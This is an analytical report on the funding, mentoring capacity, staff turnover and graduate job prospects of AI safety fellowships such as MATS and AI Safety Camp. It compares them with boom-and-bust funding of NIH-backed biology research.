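MATS's mentors seem to be mostly unpaid, as MATS has thanked them for having "volunteered to give their time". The Cape Town fellowship's budget included nothing for mentors. Other programs have published little about what they pay mentors. Mentors in AI companies' fellowships are company employees, and AI Safety Camp's research leads can get a small stipend.

MATS helps mentors by advertising the places, organizing the selection of applicants, and housing the fellows. Mentors also get research assistants whom they might later hire. Neel Nanda wrote on MATS's Manifund page that he had mentored many more people than he would have on his own. By 2026 he had worked with about 60, equivalent to more than a tenth of MATS's alumni, so his stopping would noticeably affect the program.

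MATS's research managers also help mentors, but don't save them much time. The median mentor in winter 2023–24 thought this help had saved four hours over the ten-week program. That is less than half an hour a week, which is not enough to take on another fellow.

Paying mentors might not free up much more of their time. Those with full-time jobs would still need their employers to let them take the time, although a fee could help independent researchers who live on grants. In any case, far more people volunteer to mentor for MATS than it accepts.

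### Did mentors or money limit MATS's cohorts?

The table shows MATS's mentors and fellows over four years. Figures for the first three cohorts come from MATS's *Summer 2022*, *Winter 2023* and an alumni profile, *Dan Valentine*. Those for summer 2024 come from another MATS profile, *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport*. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor | Applicants to mentor |
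|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 | – |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 | – |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 | – |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 23 | 2.7 | – |
| Summer 2024 | About 90 | 40 | 2.3 | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 80 expected | – | – | 87 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 | 115 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 planned | 100 planned | 1.2 | – |

MATS's counts vary slightly. It has also reported 5 mentors for its early program and 20 for winter 2023–24. For winter 2024–25, Ryan Kidd first announced 78 mentor applicants, but MATS later counted 87.

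The number of mentors probably limited the size of MATS's summer 2022 cohort more than funding did. Money was plentiful across the field, each mentor already had more than four fellows on average, and the next cohort nearly doubled when MATS added ten mentors.

By 2023, a lack of money was limiting how many fellows MATS could take. Between that summer and the following winter, it gained eight mentors but only three fellows because it couldn't pay for everyone its mentors wanted. The evidence from summer 2024 is even clearer, because MATS ended up with about 90 fellows instead of the 61 or fewer it had expected. It must have been able to find suitable fellows and mentors within a few months once it could pay for more places.

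Prospective mentors requested 223 fellows for winter 2024–25, or about 2.6 each. A panel of 12 advisors rated these mentors out of 10. MATS generally accepted those who scored at least 7, and took some who scored between 5 and 7 to broaden the range of research. It had chosen these thresholds partly to select good mentors and partly to end up with about 80 fellows. With more money, MATS could have lowered the thresholds, but some of the extra fellows would then have worked with lower-rated mentors. Without the distribution of the ratings, one can't tell how many of the 223 places MATS would have considered worth funding.

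Choosing mentors also takes senior people's time. MATS invited about 30 people to join its mentor selection panel, and fewer than half were available. The median application went to four panel members, so each member probably reviewed around 29 applications.

For summer 2026, MATS planned to have 100 mentors and 120 fellows. If those mentors had wanted as many fellows as earlier mentor applicants did, an average of 2.6 each, they could have taken about 260, so a shortage of willing mentors probably didn't limit the cohort. MATS may have been short of office space, staff or money, or its mentors may have wanted fewer fellows each.

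The number of mentors also overstates the amount of mentoring, because several mentors may be supervising the same fellow. In MATS's largest shared stream, the "megastream", dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects to the fellows, who have about a week to try some out. The person who pitched a project usually becomes its main mentor, and others can join as co-mentors.

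MATS may still be right that mentors' time is scarce. It has more volunteers than it can use, but the researchers it most wants may have only a few hours a week to give. With three cohorts a year, it also has to ask for those hours more often. Three cohorts of 100 mentors each would have 300 mentoring places a year, compared with 114 for two cohorts the size of summer 2025's.

### Do mentors come back?

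No program appears to publish regular figures on returning mentors, but MATS has released enough data for a rough estimate. Its call for winter 2023–24 applications counted 26 mentors since late 2021. The first three cohorts in the table had 39 mentoring places in total. If MATS counted mentors the same way each time, at least 13 of those places went to people who had mentored in an earlier cohort.

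In winter 2023–24, 7 of MATS's 23 mentors had mentored there before. The other 19 of its 26 earlier mentors (73%) did not take part that winter. Some may have been too busy or taken one winter off, and MATS may have turned others down, since it selects mentors again for each cohort. To find out whether unstable funding drives mentors away, a program would have to record whom it invited back and why people declined. MATS still found 16 new mentors despite the 2023 funding shortage.

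New mentors may not fully replace the ones who left, even if they supervise just as well. Teichman's interviewees gave much more weight to an evaluation from an AI safety researcher they knew than to an ordinary academic reference. A fellow whose mentor is unknown to employers would get a less useful recommendation.

### What do programs lose when staff leave?

Grants and donations fund most program staff's salaries, so a bust affects staff more directly than mentors. AI Safety Camp lost its operations coordinator after freezing salaries in 2023. Apart Research's full-time staff fell by about half in 2025, and Arkose closed. When MATS published Teichman's findings, it said that without three of its funders it could not have kept the employees who made the study possible.

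Some of what mentors and program staff know is hard to write down. Linda Linsefors, for example, talked to every research lead in her part of AI Safety Camp's ninth edition about how their project might reduce the risk from AI. A project plan doesn't record how well a lead answered her objections. She stayed on as an advisor when she stopped organizing, which kept some of that judgment available, but the camp still hoped to hire someone to help Robert Kralisch assess technical proposals.

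Research managers at MATS know both the mentors and the fellows, and meet most of them every week. MATS uses managers' and fellows' ratings of mentors to decide how many fellows a returning mentor should get. If a manager leaves, MATS keeps the ratings, but a replacement may not know why one mentor scored badly or how to work with another.

Administrative knowledge is easier to pass on, but mistakes can affect a fellow's place in the program. MATS arranges J-1 visas for fellows who need them to come to the United States. Those fellows can't participate part-time while in the country, though they can if they work remotely or from Britain. A new employee who didn't know this might agree to a part-time schedule that a fellow's visa doesn't allow.

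There is little data on how much staff turnover harms these programs. None seems to have published its turnover or the time it takes to train a replacement. AI Safety Camp's budgets give a rough measure of an organizer's value. The camp estimates that a third organizer would let it host ten more projects.

Former staff may also be hard to hire back. Teichman's interviewees reported growing demand for people who can support research and manage projects across organizations. Research managers at training programs have many of these skills, so those laid off when funding falls may have taken other jobs by the time it recovers.

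### How departures and refusals can feed each other

Austin Chen of Manifund wondered whether AI Safety Camp's losses of organizers and donors were making each other worse. There is some evidence for both effects. The camp did lose staff because of a shortage of money, as its operations coordinator left after the salary freeze. Chen listed Linsefors's departure among his reasons for not giving more, although he was unsure how much to read into it.

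But these were different departures. The one that worried Chen was that of Linsefors, who said she was mainly tired of organizing. A donor who took her departure as a sign of trouble would have been mistaken, but that mistake could still have cost the camp money.

The cycle could also work through project quality. If an understaffed camp gives research leads less help, as Linsefors thought it had, their weaker plans might put off a funder like Oliver Habryka. This probably doesn't explain Habryka's own refusal, though, because he seems to have been assessing the 2023 edition, and the camp would have chosen most of those projects before it lost its coordinator.

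Organizers could make this less likely by telling donors why someone is leaving and who will take over. That would not help if the person is leaving because the program can't pay them.

### Programs that need fewer established mentors

AI Safety Camp largely avoids the shortage of mentors by using research leads. Linsefors argued that planning and leading a project is much easier than giving someone general guidance on research. Leads must submit a written plan, which the camp helps them improve if necessary, and in return they get a team. The tenth edition had 32 projects, and the camp didn't have to recruit 32 senior researchers to run them.

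AI Safety Camp also produces some of its own leads. On its 2025 fundraising page, Karl von Wendt wrote that he joined as a participant in 2022 and led a team the next year. Chris Leong and Orpheus Lummis also took part before leading projects. Tristan Williams, another lead, reported that two members of his team had since made AI safety their focus.

It is uncertain how much quality the camp gives up. Habryka thought its newer leads were much weaker than earlier ones. Lucius Bushnaq, who attended in 2022 when the camp had many established mentors, looked briefly at the ninth edition's projects and thought they were no worse on average than those from his year. Neither compared what participants learned, and the camp's commissioned evaluation covered only editions up to Bushnaq's.

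Research leads also create more work for organizers, who have to assess people they don't know and help them plan. A shortage of senior researchers would therefore affect the camp less than MATS, but the camp depends more on a few staff, whose pay comes from its yearly fundraising appeals.

An established mentor can reach more people by teaching them as a group first. In winter 2023–24, Nanda began with a remote course for 30 people who could compete for a place in the research phase, plus auditors who weren't eligible. He then chose ten of the 30, mainly based on a short project they did in pairs, which let him see people work before he committed to supervising them for months. The course still cost money, and there wasn't enough to give everyone a stipend. Of all the participants, apparently including auditors, 24 received $4,800 each and 15 received no stipend.

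MATS's alumni can also help with later cohorts. In winter 2023–24, ten of them graded fellows' research plans, and several led discussion groups. At least three of that winter's 16 new mentors were former fellows. Jesse Hoogland and Asa Cooper Stickland had been fellows in winter 2022–23, and Jessica Rumbelow in summer 2022.

A smaller cohort today could therefore leave MATS with fewer mentors later, though the effect is small at first. About 2% of the people MATS had supported by autumn 2023 (three of 155) became mentors. At that rate, MATS would lose less than one mentor over the next year or so by admitting 30 fewer fellows. The loss would probably grow later, when the missing fellows would have had enough experience to supervise others.

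## What becomes of graduates when money does not follow them?

Fellows usually stop being paid when the fellowship ends. They then need a job, a degree course or a grant, and their chances depend largely on decisions that funders make long after the program chose its participants. MATS, for example, took applications for its autumn 2026 cohort until 7 June. The main program ends on 4 December, and a fellow who stays for a six-month extension will be looking for work around June 2027, a year after applying.

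Funding can change completely within a year, as it did when the FTX Future Fund opened and collapsed in less than nine months. A program that expands in a boom may therefore send its largest cohort into a bust. Conversely, a small cohort from a lean year can graduate just as employers start hiring again.

### The summer of 2023

Many SERI MATS participants applied to the LTFF in 2023 for money to continue their research, just as the fund was running short. In the appeal by Linch and calebp, Oliver Habryka called these applications better than usual and highly time-sensitive. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, looked at a batch of AI safety applications and wanted to fund a third to a half of the projects, but the LTFF was on course to fund a much smaller share.

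MATS chose its summer 2023 cohort after FTX collapsed, so these graduates had not been recruited in a boom. They had difficulty because Open Philanthropy had paid for the program, but many who wanted to continue depended on a different funder, the LTFF.

The following winter, MATS asked its scholars at the start and end of the program what obstacles they faced to a career in AI safety research. Most obstacles became less common, but more scholars named funding at the end than at the start, and by then only a lack of publications was more common. Scholars also became more confident about submitting a grant proposal, with 69% feeling unconfident at the start and 82% feeling confident by the end. Of the 42 who applied to the LTFF for money to stay on, 30 got it.

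The survey is a poor measure of how much money was available. Fewer of the summer 2023 scholars reported funding as an obstacle as the program went on, even though the LTFF was short of money. MATS thought that fewer mentors had hired their scholars straight after the winter program, and that people who had just received a stipend might not have been thinking about funding when they first answered.

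Mentors also judged what 56 of the winter scholars could achieve within a year if they wanted to. They thought 23 could get an offer from an AI company's safety team and nine could found a research organization. Most of the others would have needed work elsewhere, or a grant, to stay in the field.

### How many graduates, and how many jobs?

In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation estimated that about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year. They did not list the fellowships or explain how they reached the total. They separately counted about 300 fellows in seven programs for people who do not plan to do research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives the same range for research fellows but appears to repeat the estimate rather than confirm it.

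The number of new job seekers is probably smaller, because some people attend more than one fellowship and others return to a degree. Almost half of MATS's winter 2023–24 scholars were students.

Nobody has a complete count of the jobs available to graduates. The best evidence is *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026), which analyzed AI safety and security vacancies on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization. The postings cover the three years to March 2026 and average about 1,200 a year. Research was among the main skills for 1,571 of them, or roughly 520 a year. If the 2026 estimate of fellows is right, four or five people will finish a research fellowship for every research vacancy advertised in an average year.

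That ratio could be too high or too low. Many employers hire without advertising, one advertisement can lead to several appointments, and a three-year average hides any recent growth. But the board may list the same job twice, and fellows compete with applicants who never held a fellowship. Some vacancies also require skills that research fellowships seldom teach. At AI companies, 49% of the postings listed information security skills, while 37% listed research skills.

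Estimates of the field's size differ widely. A rough count in 2025 found the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them in technical work, up from 400 in 2022. Kairos and Constellation described "a few thousand researchers" and a few hundred people in other roles. By the smaller count, there would be about twice as many fellows in 2026 as there were people working in the field in 2025.

### How a queue forms

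A sudden increase in places can leave graduates waiting for work even if no funder cuts anything. Suppose that 600 graduates look for AI safety work each year and 600 suitable jobs and grants become available. Funders then pay for more places, and the number of graduates rises to 1,000 a year. Openings grow by only 100 a year, because employers have to find supervisors and raise money before they can hire. A quarter of the people who find nothing in a given year give up, and the rest keep looking:

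still waiting = (already waiting + new graduates − openings) × 0.75

| Year | Already waiting | New graduates | Openings | Give up | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 0 | 600 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 700 | 75 | 225 |
| 2 | 225 | 1,000 | 800 | 106 | 319 |
| 3 | 319 | 1,000 | 900 | 105 | 314 |
| 4 | 314 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 79 | 235 |

Openings increase every year, but a job seeker's chance of finding one falls from 70% in the first year to 65% in the second, because new graduates compete with those still waiting. By the fourth year there is an opening for every new graduate, but at the end of that year 235 people are still waiting and another 365 have given up.

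A queue can be short because many people have given up. If half of the unsuccessful people gave up each year instead of a quarter, only 69 would be waiting after four years, but 531 would have left.

A bust makes the queue longer because programs have already recruited the next graduates. If openings fell to 600 in the second year, 469 people would be waiting at the end of that year instead of 319. Programs could admit fewer people, but that would not help much until those smaller cohorts graduated.

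Some graduates take another fellowship. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that 11.1% of 647 current and former fellows had done another fellowship after the one it examined. The share was 20.2% for ERA and 6.9% for MATS. It described this as seemingly inefficient, since the programs were all meant to lead directly to jobs. A commenter replied that some people may simply need six months of training instead of three. Either way, someone who does a second fellowship takes a place that a newcomer could have had.

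### What graduates went on to do

Published figures suggest that most graduates of the selective fellowships stay in the field. In the 2024 survey by MATS, 78% of respondents were working on alignment or control (keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned). Of all respondents, 49% did this work in jobs or internships and 29% did it as independent researchers, who probably depended most on grants.

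Only 72 people answered, 46% of the alumni from the first four programs. The true share working on alignment or control could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others did, to 90%, if all of them did. It is probably below the 78% found among respondents, because people with good news may be more willing to answer a survey from their old program, but there is no way to tell from the survey how far below.

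A newer survey does not solve this problem. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, part of MATS's analysis of its admissions, describes 123 responses from the third quarter of 2025, about 28% of the 446 alumni MATS counted late that year. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to respond.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* looked up alumni of nine fellowships on LinkedIn instead of relying on their answers, and estimated that about 80% still worked in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. It classified jobs using AI tools and its author's judgment, without a formal definition of AI safety work, and called the result a rough indication. The dataset included only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, which for MATS was about half of its alumni. People who have left the field have less reason to mention it, so the estimate may be too high.

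The definition of AI safety work can matter a lot in small samples. MATS listed three alumni who said they worked on AI capabilities. Two trained models at Anthropic, but the third worked at an incubator on "AI safety-boosting startups", which others might call safety work.

Even a perfect count of graduates working in AI safety would not show how many the program had brought into the field. BlueDot Impact examined this question for 342 people who took its online course in 2022. It found that 18 were working on AI safety when it accepted them and 123 were doing so roughly full time by early 2024. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had already wanted to work in the field, and BlueDot thought the course had helped them get there sooner or do better work. It believed most of the other 20 would not have entered AI safety without the course.

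The course could therefore claim that 37% of its participants now worked in the field, or that it had changed the direction of at most about 6% of them. The 6% figure leaves out anyone who would have given up without the course, so the true effect may lie between the two.

MATS also has difficulty estimating its effect. One of its alumni reported in the MATS survey that the program had helped them reach their current position more than six months sooner and had made that position somewhat better. MATS could get a better estimate by tracking the people on its summer 2026 waiting list who did not get in.

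A grantmaker who commented on *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found fellowships puzzling to evaluate. If a funder can't tell whether graduates are struggling because the training was poor or because nobody had money to hire them, it may cut funding for a good program when jobs are scarce.

### What a paid extension can do

A paid extension gives graduates more time to publish, which helps because MATS's winter scholars named their publication record as an obstacle more often than anything else. It also gives employers more work to judge them by. In interviews for MATS, employers told Teichman that three-month projects were often too short to show whether someone could work independently or needed close supervision.

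In 2024, however, the extension depended heavily on the grants that graduates were already struggling to get. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 winter scholars who applied for it. An extension funded this way is hardest to get when grants are scarce, which is when graduates most need it. MATS now arranges the funding itself, so a fellow's chance of staying depends less on the LTFF and more on MATS's own finances.

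An extension also delays the search for work without creating any jobs. If 96 of 120 fellows stay for another six months, most will then look for work alongside graduates of another cohort. The delay helps if funding recovers in the meantime. If it doesn't, the program has paid for more research and better applications, but the fellows face the same shortage of jobs.

There is little evidence on how much extensions improve careers. For the extension that began in spring 2024, MATS collected 16 responses to an end-of-program survey and followed up with 18 people about five months later. To measure the benefit, MATS would also have to compare them with similar scholars who didn't stay.

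Some employers would prefer shorter programs. They suggested to Teichman that these could be four-week work trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many candidates. Participants would produce less research, and those who were not hired would have less to show for their time.

### Which people are scarce?

Thousands of fellows are graduating, but employers still complain of a shortage of people because they are mostly looking for more experience than the fellowships provide. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that more than ten hiring managers wanted people who could lead work independently from the start. Teichman's interviewees said much the same and gave the shortage of supervisors as the reason.

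They also expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI systems took over more of it. MATS told a reader that it had not formally checked the predictions in its similar 2024 report, though it thought the main types of researcher described there were still useful. Programs would be unwise to plan around the new forecast until someone checks the 2024 predictions.

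*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that programs probably reject many people who could do useful work, because selection is so competitive and imprecise. A shortage of supervisors therefore doesn't mean that programs are admitting too many juniors. In a forum discussion, one applicant suggested paying bounties to anyone who answered a published research question, so that people could contribute without a fellowship or a mentor. A mentor replied that checking the answers would take too much time. Another researcher couldn't afford to work unpaid for nine months in the hope of winning £60,000, because a failed project would leave him with nothing.

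Kairos and Constellation consider the shortage of generalists the tightest constraint. By generalists they mean people who know the field well and who run programs, manage projects, recruit staff or assess grants. They reported that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract five or fewer qualified applicants out of hundreds. They based this on their own hiring, two years of running programs and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. They had a reason to stress the shortage, because they were also announcing the Generator Residency, a three-month program to train 15 to 30 generalists.

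The comparison of 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows with 300 others is weaker evidence than it looks. The same source estimated that the field had a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles, so both groups have roughly one new fellow for each person already working. The number of qualified applicants per vacancy is better evidence, but it depends on what employers count as qualified. A reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* pointed out that environmental, labor and religious movements employ tens of thousands of experienced organizers, and suggested that AI safety groups were not looking in the right places.

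Zurek's data give some support to the case for generalists. Of 349 leadership vacancies, 52% listed management skills and only 9% listed research. Yet across all postings, research was the most common requirement, at 43%, compared with 14% for management. Employers can want more researchers in total and still find managers harder to hire, but the postings don't show how long each job stayed empty.

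The evidence is thinnest for founders. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid data on whether the field has too few founders, and offers only a guess that people start a few dozen organizations a year. Founders could create jobs for other graduates still looking for work, and MATS now has a track for founders. But a new organization has to raise money before it can hire anyone, so in a bust its founder may compete for the same grants as the people it was meant to employ.

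## What does research on other sciences show about stop-start funding?

Nobody has published a controlled study of how unstable funding affects people entering AI safety. The closest evidence comes from American biology, where one agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), funds much of the academic research. Economists have studied what happens to trainees when NIH money arrives late or stops growing.

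### When a grant arrives late

A typical academic biology lab depends on an R01, a multi-year NIH grant that pays for one senior scientist's research, including the salaries of people in the lab. The scientist can apply to renew it, but the old grant sometimes runs out before the new money arrives. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) examined gaps of more than 30 days and traced where the labs' staff ended up.

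The researchers used universities' payment records to identify who worked in each lab, and tax and earnings records to find where those people worked later. They then compared how outcomes changed over time for staff whose lab had a funding gap and staff whose lab had continuous funding. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out constant differences between the groups, such as one group always having been more likely to leave research. It can't rule out a cause that appeared at the same time as the gap. For example, if a lab's research had started to go badly, NIH might have hesitated over the renewal and staff might have left anyway.

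In labs with a single R01 grant, a funding gap raised the chance that a staff member was later not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40%, which implies a rise from about 7.5% to 10.5%. About half of the extra three people in every 100 seem to have left the country permanently, judging by the 2020 census, and they were 90% less likely to publish in a given year. Staff who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than their peers in continuously funded labs.

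Trainees, meaning graduate students and postdocs (people with a recent PhD in a temporary research job), would soon have left the lab anyway, so their departure is not a sign of harm, though a worse next job may be. They also have less time than permanent staff to wait for funding. Tham and colleagues found that trainees were even more likely than other staff to leave the country and stop publishing, and that their earnings were among those that fell most.

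The restriction to labs with one R01 is important because a scientist without a second grant to pay people from may have to let them go while waiting for a renewal, even if the renewal is certain.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003, the US government raised the annual budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from about $14 billion to $27 billion. *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) examines what happened next. The budget grew by 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, then stayed almost level. Adjusted for general inflation, NIH spent 6.6% less in 2007 than in 2004. Scientists' chances of getting a grant fell by about a third, even though this bust was mild compared with the collapse of the FTX Future Fund.

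The table covers R01s and similar grants. The totals are calculated from the yearly figures in Freeman and Van Reenen.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from people new to NIH funding | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Their success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Applications from people NIH had funded before | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Their success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |
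| Total awards | 6,327 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Overall success rate | 31% | 30% | 21% |

During the doubling, awards kept pace with applications. Afterwards NIH made fewer awards, while applications rose by another 18% between 2003 and 2006. The success rate in 2006 would have been about 25% if only awards had changed, and about the same if only applications had changed, so the two changes lowered it by roughly equal amounts.

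NIH made fewer of these awards in 2006 than in 1998, even though its budget had almost doubled. One reason was that the average new grant had grown from about $217,000 in 1997 to $360,000 in 2006.

Some of the extra applications came from scientists trying again after a rejection. In 2003, NIH received 1.7 submissions for each new project it eventually funded, and by 2007 it received 2.1. Freeman and Van Reenen stress resubmission, but their figures also show that the number of applicants rose by 15% between 2003 and 2006, which accounts for most of the increase in applications. Many of them were not recent trainees, since the number of previously funded applicants grew faster than the number of new ones. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter version of the analysis in Issues in Science and Technology, predicts that applications would eventually fall as unsuccessful scientists left and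 young people chose other careers.

### What happened to the trainees

Labs had used the new money to grow. The economist Adam Jaffe, in *Double research funding?*, called training more scientists and expanding or building labs a natural response. The number of postdocs in the biological sciences rose by 18% during the doubling, while the number of scientists running labs barely changed. Many of the additional postdocs came from abroad.

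Most of these postdocs do not appear in the table because a scientist usually needs a faculty job before applying for an R01. In the 1970s, about three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen thought that no more than 20–30% could expect an academic research position in the 2000s. This problem began before the doubling. The number of postdocs for every tenured professor in the life sciences had already risen from 0.54 in 1987 to 0.77 in 1999. The doubling added more people competing for jobs, and many of them finished training after the budget had stopped growing.

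Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a model that economists normally apply to investment in factories and machines:

researchers this year = new researchers + researchers last year × (1 − share who leave)

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 5% of them leave each year, and funders want to add 100 a year until there are 1,500. The field needs 150 new researchers in the first year, 100 to grow and 50 to replace those who left. By the fifth year it needs 170. Once it reaches 1,500, it needs only 75 a year to stay there, so openings for newcomers fall by more than half even though nobody has cut the budget.

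Freeman and Van Reenen also assumed in their model that fast growth is disproportionately disruptive. If disruption rises with the square of the number of people added in a year, adding 500 researchers in one year causes five times as much disruption as adding 100 a year for five years. They therefore preferred gradual growth. They could not show that it would have produced more science, because there was no slower-growing NIH to compare with, but they noted that the number of biomedical papers from American labs rose steadily after 1999 without speeding up.

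Lab heads may have suffered less than their trainees. Freeman and Van Reenen cite an analysis by Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, who compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with those who narrowly missed one. Winning had only a small effect on how much a scientist published, though the effect was larger for younger scientists. A lab head who loses a grant may find other money and continue, but a postdoc's contract may end before that money arrives.

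Michael Teitelbaum, a demographer who studies the scientific workforce, counts the NIH doubling as the fifth cycle of alarm, boom and bust in American science since the Second World War. The others were a boom in physics, the expansion after Sputnik's launch, another in the 1980s, and the technology bubbles that began around 1995. Each time, the government worried that the country was falling behind and responded with more temporary visas or with more money, which later ran out. The pattern has recurred in different fields, so mistakes specific to NIH probably don't fully explain it.

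### The research cuts of 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, NIH terminated 2,291 active grants, withdrawing $2.45 billion, and froze another 1,534 grants, according to *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers’ demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Early-career researchers were among the hardest hit. Oliveira and colleagues consider them especially vulnerable because they usually put all their effort into a single grant.

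NIH also supported over 2,700 fewer projects in the 2025 fiscal year, a fall of about 15% in competitive grants, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But a government spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal (2026) that NIH had provided $27.17 billion that year, more than the year before. Both figures can be right if NIH made larger grants or paid for several years of a project at once. Either way, the same money would reach fewer labs, and trainees in the labs that missed out would not benefit from the higher total.

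Some trainees lost their own fellowships. *Patterns and implications of 2025 NIH-F31 grant terminations* (Jaramillo and Harkness, 2026) reports that the 2025 terminations affected 405 of NIH's F31 fellowships, which support individual PhD students. Late that year, 183 remained terminated, 186 had possibly been reinstated after court rulings, and most of the others were frozen. Of these 405, 60% of the fellowships meant to promote diversity were still terminated, compared with 15% of the general fellowships. Jaramillo and Harkness read the project descriptions and found that 323 of the 405 projects were not mainly about diversity or sexual and gender minorities. They also cite researchers who had won their grants back but still faced delays in getting the money.

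The National Science Foundation, which funds most other sciences, changed direction even faster. It cut its graduate fellowships from about 2,000 to 1,000 in April 2025, later added 500, and awarded 2,500 for 2026–27 (Hammond, Flores and colleagues, 2026, *Early career researcher responses to 2025 United States federal science funding disruptions*). The foundation also stopped accepting second-year PhD students, so anyone who had planned to apply in their second year could not benefit from the larger round.

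Universities passed the uncertainty on to applicants. In March 2025, UMass Chan Medical School withdrew all 65 of its provisional offers to graduate students, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *NIH grants plummeted $2.3 billion in Trump's first months*. The school later admitted ten people, all of whom already worked in its labs, so equally able outsiders had no chance of a place.

A long record did not guarantee continued funding. INDY Week reported that the University of North Carolina lost a research-training grant that it had held for 35 years and that paid nine postdocs and graduate students in 2025. In *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026), the Harvard biologist Sean Eddy told Michigan Public that losing funding had set his lab back by a decade, and his team was gone. At 60, he thought he probably could not recover, and a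 hiring freeze made it unlikely that a younger scientist would take over the lab.

Surveys suggest the disruption is widespread, but they are weak evidence of how many people will leave science. In *The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain Survey Evidence from 2025-2026* (2026), 68.6% of respondents said that delayed or canceled government funding was affecting their careers. Hammond and colleagues found that many early-career researchers had considered leaving research or the country, but only 30 people answered their main survey, and people with bad experiences had more reason to answer. CIDRAP noted in *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts* that Oliveira and colleagues did not measure long-term effects on careers. It will take several years of employment records to learn whether these cuts did more lasting damage than the short gaps Tham and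 colleagues studied.

### What carries over to AI safety

Of the findings from other sciences, the danger of relying on one grant probably applies best to AI safety programs. Arkose closed when a single large grant ran out, much as a lab with only one R01 may lose its staff when that grant lapses. But a second funder may protect an AI safety program less than a second NIH grant protects a lab, because both funders may depend on the same few wealthy donors.

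Funding for AI safety has also grown much faster than NIH's budget did, which took five years to double. Coefficient Giving expected its commitments to the field to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If Freeman and Van Reenen's model applies, demand for new AI safety researchers could fall sharply even if spending only levels off. The comparison is imperfect because some of this money goes to computing power, which a funder can increase quickly without training anyone.

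Fellowships that last months should leave people less exposed than a PhD, because someone who can't find work after a 12-week fellowship has risked far less time than a biologist who can't find work after years of training. Programs can also correct the number of people they train sooner, since fellows look for jobs about a year after applying. But late funding can do more damage to a short program. A 30-day gap is a small part of a multi-year grant but more than a third of a 12-week fellowship, so organizers are more likely to shrink or postpone the cohort than to interrupt it. The harm then falls mainly on applicants and on graduates who want to continue.

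The 20% loss of earnings is unlikely to apply to people with good alternatives. A software engineer who gives up on AI safety may earn more elsewhere, which makes the loss to the field harder to see because employment records would show a successful career. To repeat the study by Tham and colleagues in AI safety, researchers would have to record whether people still worked on safety, not just whether they had a job.

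Other participants look more like NIH's trainees. Someone who comes to Berkeley on a visa for MATS may have to leave the country when the program ends, and AI Safety Camp's participants in low-income countries may have no well-paid technology job to return to.

AI companies give graduates another source of work. In biology, Freeman and Van Reenen likewise expected most postdocs to end up in research jobs outside universities, but still described the end of the doubling as a career crisis for young scientists. A job at a company may not let graduates do the research they trained for. AI companies may also hire fewer people when philanthropy shrinks, because some of the largest potential donors hold shares in them.

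The LTFF's funding shortage in 2023 could provide a more direct test, because the fund delayed its lower-rated grants. Researchers could compare people just above the cutoff, whom the fund paid on time, with people just below it, who had to wait. The two groups should have been about equally promising, so a difference in how many still work on AI safety would suggest how much the delay mattered. There may be few people near the cutoff, but the fund already has the ratings, and many applicants should be easy to trace.

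## When should a program be kept alive through a lean year, and how?

When a program can't raise enough money for its next cohort, its organizers can close it or keep a few people on and wait. People who favor closing argue that funders compare many proposals, so if every funder declines one, they probably expect more from the others. Closing also frees the staff for other work, as when Arkose's founder moved to FAR.AI, and lets donors support something better.

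More training may also be less useful than it once was. In August 2026, EA Funds argued that the field has many ways to find and develop people but far fewer ways to start new organizations. EA Funds had a reason to stress this gap, because it was raising money for a new fund for early-stage projects. But if its argument is right, the staff of a struggling fellowship might do more good by founding a new organization.

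An organization can close without wasting what it has built. The LTFF announced the same month that it would close, with about $3.7 million left. According to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its managers wanted to do other work, and applicants could apply to many more funders than in 2017. The LTFF planned to give a quarter of the money to the new AI fund and spend the rest on its existing applicants and similar projects. This would be harder for a training program, because an organizer's knowledge of mentors and participants is harder to hand over than money and applications.

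### How much does a refusal say?

The opposing view is that funders are few, busy and alike in their opinions, so their refusals are not strong evidence against a program. The former participant who gave AI Safety Camp €5,000 took this position in the discussion of the camp's January 2024 appeal, and said he was unimpressed by the competence of AI safety funders.

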